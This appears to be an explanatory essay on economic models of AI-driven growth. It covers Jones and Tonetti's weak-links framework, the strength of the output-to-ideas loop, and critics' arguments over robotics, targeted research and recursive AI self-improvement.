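In the business calibration, the three paths look the same for the first 75 years, so if machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth this century hardly depends on whether some tasks will always need a person. In the computer calibration, this matters by the 2050s, because only permanent human tasks prevent the explosion.

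### Why the explosion is slow

For the baseline ending, a single number, Φ, measures the strength of the loop. It is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when an extra 1% of total output goes once around. In the business calibration, 1% more output pays for 1% more research. Because ideas get harder to find, this supports only a third of a percent more ideas in the long run. Every 1% more ideas makes people 0.5% better at their tasks and machines 4.13% better. Altogether,

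Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95.

The factor 0.57 is capital's share of income divided by labour's. Dividing by labour's share accounts for the extra investment that a richer economy makes, as in the 2011 model.

The rounds add up like those of the intermediate goods multiplier. When Φ is below one, each round is smaller than the one before, and growth settles at

Φ × population growth ÷ (1−Φ).

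With Φ at 0.95 and population growth of 1% a year, the economy's growth rate approaches 19% a year, but this takes a very long time. With a constant population, growth would eventually stop.

When Φ is above one, each round is larger than the last. The computer calibration has a Φ of 2.06. If Φ were exactly 2, the growth rate would be proportional to income, so each doubling of income would take half as long as the previous one, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. Jones and Tonetti estimate this time as 1 ÷ ((Φ−1) × initial growth), which gives 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40, because the estimate tracks a single variable, while in the model both ideas and capital have to accumulate.

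A second formula connects Φ to the elasticity of substitution:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + automation rate ÷ (1−σ)) ÷ 3%,

where 3% is the initial growth of total output. Lowering σ lowers Φ and so weakens the loop. But even at σ = 0, with no substitution between tasks at all, the formula gives a Φ of 1.5 for the computer calibration. Growth would still explode, after roughly 48 years instead of 23 by the simple estimate. Weak links delay the explosion in this case, but they can't prevent it if machines keep taking over the tasks that remain.

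In the business calibration, Φ is so close to the threshold of one that which side it falls on matters little. Φ would exceed one if capital's long-run share of income were 38% rather than 36%, and in 2023 the share was 42%. Even at 42%, the simple estimate puts the explosion about 300 years away.

Small changes affect the computer calibration far more than the business scenario. In slides from May 2026, Jones calls the computer calibration "Moore's Law Everywhere", and growth in 2040 is 13.0% rather than 9.6%. Income in 2050 is 23.5 times trend, up from 7.4 times in March. The version that Bayesian Investor discussed in July also has 13% growth by 2040. In the business scenario, income in 2060 exceeds trend by 19% in the January version, 13% in March's and 15% in May's.

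### Slow benefits and fast harms

The delay may give humanity time to deal with inequality, political economy and the existential risks of AI, according to a summary of a seminar that Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026. Jones's example of slow change is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after the desert race that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised in 2005.

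Jones expects harms to arrive sooner than large benefits. Large benefits require machines to take over nearly all of the weak links, but damage to a single link can cause a disaster. He gives the example of an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, which a bad actor could use to hack the financial system or a virology lab long before robots can rewire a house.

In the CES function, GDP can fall much more from losing software than it can rise from improving it. At σ = 0.3, making software infinitely productive raises GDP by 0.9%. Losing half of software's output would lower GDP by about 3%, and losing nine tenths would cut it in half. These losses assume that nobody adapts. In practice, banks and hospitals would restore backups or go back to paper, so the damage would be smaller and probably temporary.

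Attackers have weak links too. Causing a pandemic takes materials and laboratory skill as well as information, and an AI that is very good at one step may be no help with the others. Jones's argument is therefore more convincing for hacking, where software can do almost every step, than for biological attacks.

Jones wants society to use the intervening years to prepare, and his slides include a rough calculation of how much that would be worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, this is about 5% of GDP a year. Jones acknowledges that the calculation leaves out how well the spending would work, but he thinks spending $100 billion on safety, or a third of 1% of American GDP, is easy to justify.

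## The case that the bottlenecks will give way

Most critics of the weak-links argument accept that an economy can't outgrow an essential input that stays scarce, but they doubt that human labour will stay scarce for long. Some expect robots to take over the remaining tasks soon, some expect research and investment to concentrate on those tasks, and some expect AI to speed up the research that improves AI.

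### How long people remain the weak link

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak in 2026, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger attributes almost all of this gap to different assumptions about when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. The blogger expects them around 2030 and interprets Jones's slower scenario as implying the 2040s or later.

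The blogger argues that AI moved about a decade ago from systems built for one task to systems whose learning carries over between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data series end between 2017 and 2023, which is too early to show much effect from this change. The software for robots now mainly needs more data and computing power, and the remaining obstacles are fairly ordinary hardware engineering problems.

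The blogger also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is only partly right, because σ measures how much any scarce task holds back the others, whether people or machines do it. If robots could do everything and factories could keep making more robots, a low σ would do little to slow growth. But the blogger expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and σ would help determine by how much.

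Capable robots wouldn't be enough for 30% growth either, because someone has to pay for them. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, the economy invests 20% of its output, the capital stock equals 2.5 years of output, and 5% of it wears out each year, so capital grows by 3% a year. If machines did every task and improved by 10% a year, the rate in the computer calibration, the capital stock would have to grow by about 20% a year for output to grow by 30%. That would require either three times as much investment or robots so cheap that each dollar of capital produces three times as much, neither of which is impossible.

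An earlier version of this debate did not depend on robots doing everything. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, asked what would happen if machines did all but a fraction f of tasks in unlimited quantities, and the economy moved all its other inputs into the tasks that remained. Output would rise by the factor

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinite automation holds the allocation of workers and capital fixed. The table compares the two formulas when machines do 90% of tasks.

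| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output if inputs stay put | Rise in output if inputs move |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| σ = 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| σ = 0 | none | 10-fold |

Moving the inputs always adds a factor of ten, because ten times as many go into each remaining task. So the disagreement is at least as much about whether displaced workers can do the remaining jobs as about σ, as the calculation with reassigned workers also suggested. The annual growth rate also depends on how long the change takes. A 27-fold rise works out to 39% a year over ten years, but 12% over thirty. Erdil and Besiroglu admitted that they had little information about f and that the change could take a long time. They put the odds at about even that this century would see widespread automation followed by explosive growth, which they defined as more than 30% a year.

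Jones responds to early predicted dates by citing self-driving cars, which are still spreading two decades after their first successes. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, uses the same example in a 2026 interview on the podcast Justified Posteriors. He thinks governments underestimate what AI will be able to do, and that people in California overestimate how quickly it will spread. Individuals quickly adopt a tool that helps with work they already do, but adoption is much slower when regulators and suppliers also have to change.

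Erdil and Besiroglu thought it unlikely that regulation would block explosive growth. They pointed to England's attempts to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers evaded these bans from the 1780s until England repealed them in the 1840s. A ban on driverless taxis would be harder to evade, because the taxis have to operate on public roads, where police can see them.

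Bryan points out that people were riding in driverless cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, ten years ago, yet Toronto, where he lives, still has none. He thinks anyone who sits in one can tell within a minute that it drives more safely than a person. Even so, he expects all of the world's 500 largest cities to have different safety rules for driverless cars than for human drivers in 2035, and wouldn't be surprised if ten or more banned the cars. One of the podcast's hosts replied that Uber had entered cities that banned it and became so popular that politicians had to allow it. Driving is also a poor guide to warehouse work, where mistakes do less harm and a company can rearrange the building to suit the robots.

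The blogger relies more on METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and especially on its measure of the length of task a model can complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would take. In March 2025 models could complete tasks of about an hour by this measure, and that length was doubling roughly every seven months. METR has since reported that the skills models need for AI research are advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

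That is strong evidence of rapid progress in software, which makes up most of METR's tasks, but it doesn't test the blogger's further claim that the pattern extends to physical work. A task also remains a weak link if AI succeeds at it only half the time, just as an electrician who wired only half of their houses correctly would not be much use.

Productivity growth doesn't yet settle whether the bottlenecks will give way. Bryan recalls that a couple of years ago he and other economists told computer scientists at an AI company that AI would add less than 1% a year to productivity through 2030, and he thinks the forecast has been right so far. That is consistent with Jones's slower scenario, and also with the blogger's view, since the blogger doesn't expect the robots for several more years. It does count against the idea that machines across the economy are already improving as fast as computers.

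Bryan suggests more direct tests. In one, a robot enters a house it has never seen, finds the ingredients and a mug, and makes coffee. Researchers in his surveys most often expect this in the early 2030s. In his own test, the owner of a general-purpose robot tells it to go into the garden and dig a hole for a fence post. He thinks robots are a long way from doing that at a reasonable cost.

### Whether effort flows to the bottleneck

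People can make money by fixing a weak link. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti's model does not allow for this incentive. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines by the same percentage at every task, so nobody can aim research at the tasks that are holding the others back.

The incentive to automate the remaining tasks could be enormous. In the simulated scenario where 3% of tasks always need people, those people eventually earn almost all of GDP, so a machine that could do their work would be worth nearly as much as the whole economy produces.

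But Jones and Tonetti's estimate of past automation already includes the effects of any efforts firms have made since 1950 to target expensive work. Firms have had good reason to automate such work throughout that time, and many expensive jobs still need people. Coey's point changes the forecast only if AI makes research into automating expensive work more successful than it used to be.

Coey thinks AI might slow the rate at which new ideas get harder to find, since it could help scientists find and combine earlier work. This could make a large difference in the slower, business calibration, where Φ, the strength of the loop from output to ideas and back, is 0.95, just too low for growth to explode. If each doubling of the stock of ideas made the next gain four times as hard rather than eight, Φ would rise to 1.43, and Jones and Tonetti's simple estimate would put the explosion about 80 years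 away.

Coey also suggests that better machines may make people more productive at the tasks they keep, as when software helps an electrician find a fault. This effect seems to matter less, because doubling the rate at which people improve, from 0.5% to 1% a year, raises Φ to 1.12 and leaves the explosion almost 300 years away.

His remaining proposal is to add digital workers to the model as a third way to do a task, alongside people and ordinary machines. The number of human workers grows slowly, but companies can add digital workers as fast as they can pay for the computers. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap a digital worker would need to be for growth to become explosive. They estimated that hardware matching the human brain's computing power would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30% a year, even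 without new technology. But if the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, explosive growth would have looked unlikely at 2023 prices.

Their estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies and assumes that AI can replace a worker at every task. The result depends mostly on this assumption about replacement, because adding digital workers doesn't help with a task that none of them can do, such as rewiring a house. If they can do every task, the model is in its full-automation case, where Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes.

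In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo asks which tasks growth requires. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of a little more of it, also grows without limit. His examples include producing energy, advancing science and keeping infrastructure running. Other work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, is useful but not necessary for growth. He called this accessory work in his July 2025 draft and supplementary work by October.

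Jones and Tonetti's model has no accessory work. Because σ is below one, every task is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense. If Restrepo is right that some work is accessory, people could keep playing professional sports, one of Jones and Tonetti's examples of a lasting human task, without slowing the rest of the economy.

Restrepo concludes that computers will eventually do all bottleneck work. If only people did some essential task, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else expanded. Sooner or later it would become worthwhile to divert some computing power to that task, however much it required. From then on, output grows as fast as computing power. If computers also do all the science, output grows a third faster than computing power, using Jones and Tonetti's figure for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth doesn't explode because Restrepo takes the growth of computing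 power as given and doesn't let rising output fund more of it.

The argument needs the strong assumption that a finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work. For physical work, Restrepo supposes that computers can control whatever machines they need. For social work, he supposes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch, as with an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and knows the patient perfectly. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit.

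Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question both assumptions. People pay to watch sport partly to see humans struggle, so more computing power may never produce a substitute for human athletes. Annual gains in microprocessor performance also fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% in 2015–2018, although the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. They also cite a study of computer vision in which people would remain cheaper than machines at many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

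Their point about demand is more damaging to the idea of accessory work. As people get richer, they spend more of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment. A kindergarten may not be needed to make more steel or chips, but if parents with plenty of everything else keep offering more for a good teacher, teaching becomes a larger part of GDP and holds back its growth.

One of their examples is out of date. To show that some abilities might need far more computing power, they cited a best AI score of 16% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, against a human average of 62%. Newer models have scored far higher. That weakens the case for lasting limits on abstract reasoning, but it is little evidence about whether chips or physical work will remain bottlenecks.

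Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, doubts that there is a known threshold at which AI could do everything. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research institute, he discussed *GATE* (2025), the institute's model of AI and growth. He said the model's largest uncertainty was its assumption that some amount of computing power would be enough to automate any given kind of work. He said the path from here to that point seems "totally made up".

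Trammell also objects to counting tasks one by one, because doing one task often makes a worker better at the next. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* quotes his example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If an AI writes the code, but the programmer takes twice as long to debug code they didn't write, the AI saves no time. Automating the debugging as well then frees the whole day. Trammell cites a study by Shen and Tamkin that found much the same effect.

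Later automation is therefore worth more than earlier automation. Jones and Tonetti's formula already implies this for the whole economy. At σ = 0.3, unlimited output at the first half of tasks (by cost) raises GDP by only 35%, while extending this to the second half raises GDP without limit. Trammell adds a reason for the same pattern within a single job. He expects the effects of AI to come later than task models predict, and then more suddenly. They could also be larger, since one AI system could learn from far more work than any person can do in a lifetime.

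In the short run, Trammell's argument supports Jones. Jones points out that radiologists are more numerous and better paid today than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Over a longer period, Trammell's argument is a reason not to extrapolate from slow early gains.

### Whether AI research has weak links of its own

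Coey also objects that Jones and Tonetti's flywheel runs through the output of the whole economy and leaves out a shorter loop in which AI directly improves AI. If that loop were strong enough, robots and everything else the critics are waiting for could arrive much sooner.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems add to the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek study such loops between fields of innovation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2025), and Jones and Tonetti list them among the economists who think explosive growth is possible. Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the 2019 chapter on AI and growth, argued in 2025 that bottlenecks may limit the gains even if AI automates research and development.

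Like Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones works with cost shares, and a rough example shows how much the result depends on σ. Suppose a laboratory spends half its research budget on people and half on computing for experiments. Replacing the people with infinitely productive AI would raise research output by only 35% if σ is 0.3, but would double it if σ is 0.5. Nobody knows σ for AI research, and estimates for capital and labour in the whole economy may be a poor guide to it.

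Large numbers of AI researchers may not make up for a missing skill. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. Greater efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, while greater capability removes weak links. A simpler model that included only the amount of research labour would imply, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

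The loop could also fail if data or computing power runs short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models both limits, along with a slower loop that might relieve them, in which AI raises output and the extra income pays for more computers and data collection. This slower loop resembles Jones and Tonetti's flywheel, and its speed depends partly on how long it takes to build chip factories and power stations.

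In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu mostly considered what happens once AI can replace people in both production and research. Using estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, they calculated that growth would accelerate if doubling all the machines raised output by more than about 60%. Few economists would dispute that this condition would be met if machines could do everything. Much of the later argument is about how far the loop can run before they can.

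Trammell thinks the standard growth model is unreliable here, but he isn't sure in which direction it errs. In the model, progress can rise without limit as the number of researchers grows, yet there is a limit to how much any number of engineers could improve an assembly line in five minutes. But large teams are inefficient partly because each person understands little of what the others are doing. A bigger AI system might understand the whole project at once, which would loosen a constraint that has slowed research.

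Some version of the loop is already running. AI companies report that using AI speeds up their own research, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes. But if ideas are getting harder to find, this might only keep progress from slowing. Jones raises the same possibility about the whole economy, where electricity and computers may have kept growth at 2% when it would otherwise have fallen.

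A major discovery by an AI would be stronger evidence, because it would show that AI can do more for research than write code faster. Bryan asks senior people at AI companies when they expect an AI to make a discovery as important for building the next model as the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 result on how to balance model size against the amount of training data. Their answers range from 2027 to 2029. Bryan adds that such a discovery wouldn't by itself imply a growth explosion, which depends on the bottlenecks that remain.

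Trammell has looked for signs of a closed loop further down the supply chain. For each dollar buyers spend on a product, he traces how much eventually goes to the owners of capital and how much to workers, including workers at every supplier. He uses the same kind of input-output tables as Jones's 2011 paper. If capital's share of the dollar reached 100%, production could continue without any people. For American semiconductors, capital's share has stayed at about half, although the detailed data appear only every five years and would not yet show a recent change.

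Trammell still thinks it more likely than not that growth will be ten times faster than today's at some point in the next fifty years. But he warns that GDP statistics might not show the change straight away. As goods become abundant, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on newer goods that are still hard to make. Measured growth could stay modest for a while even after machines had taken over every task, because the weak links would be new products instead of human workers.
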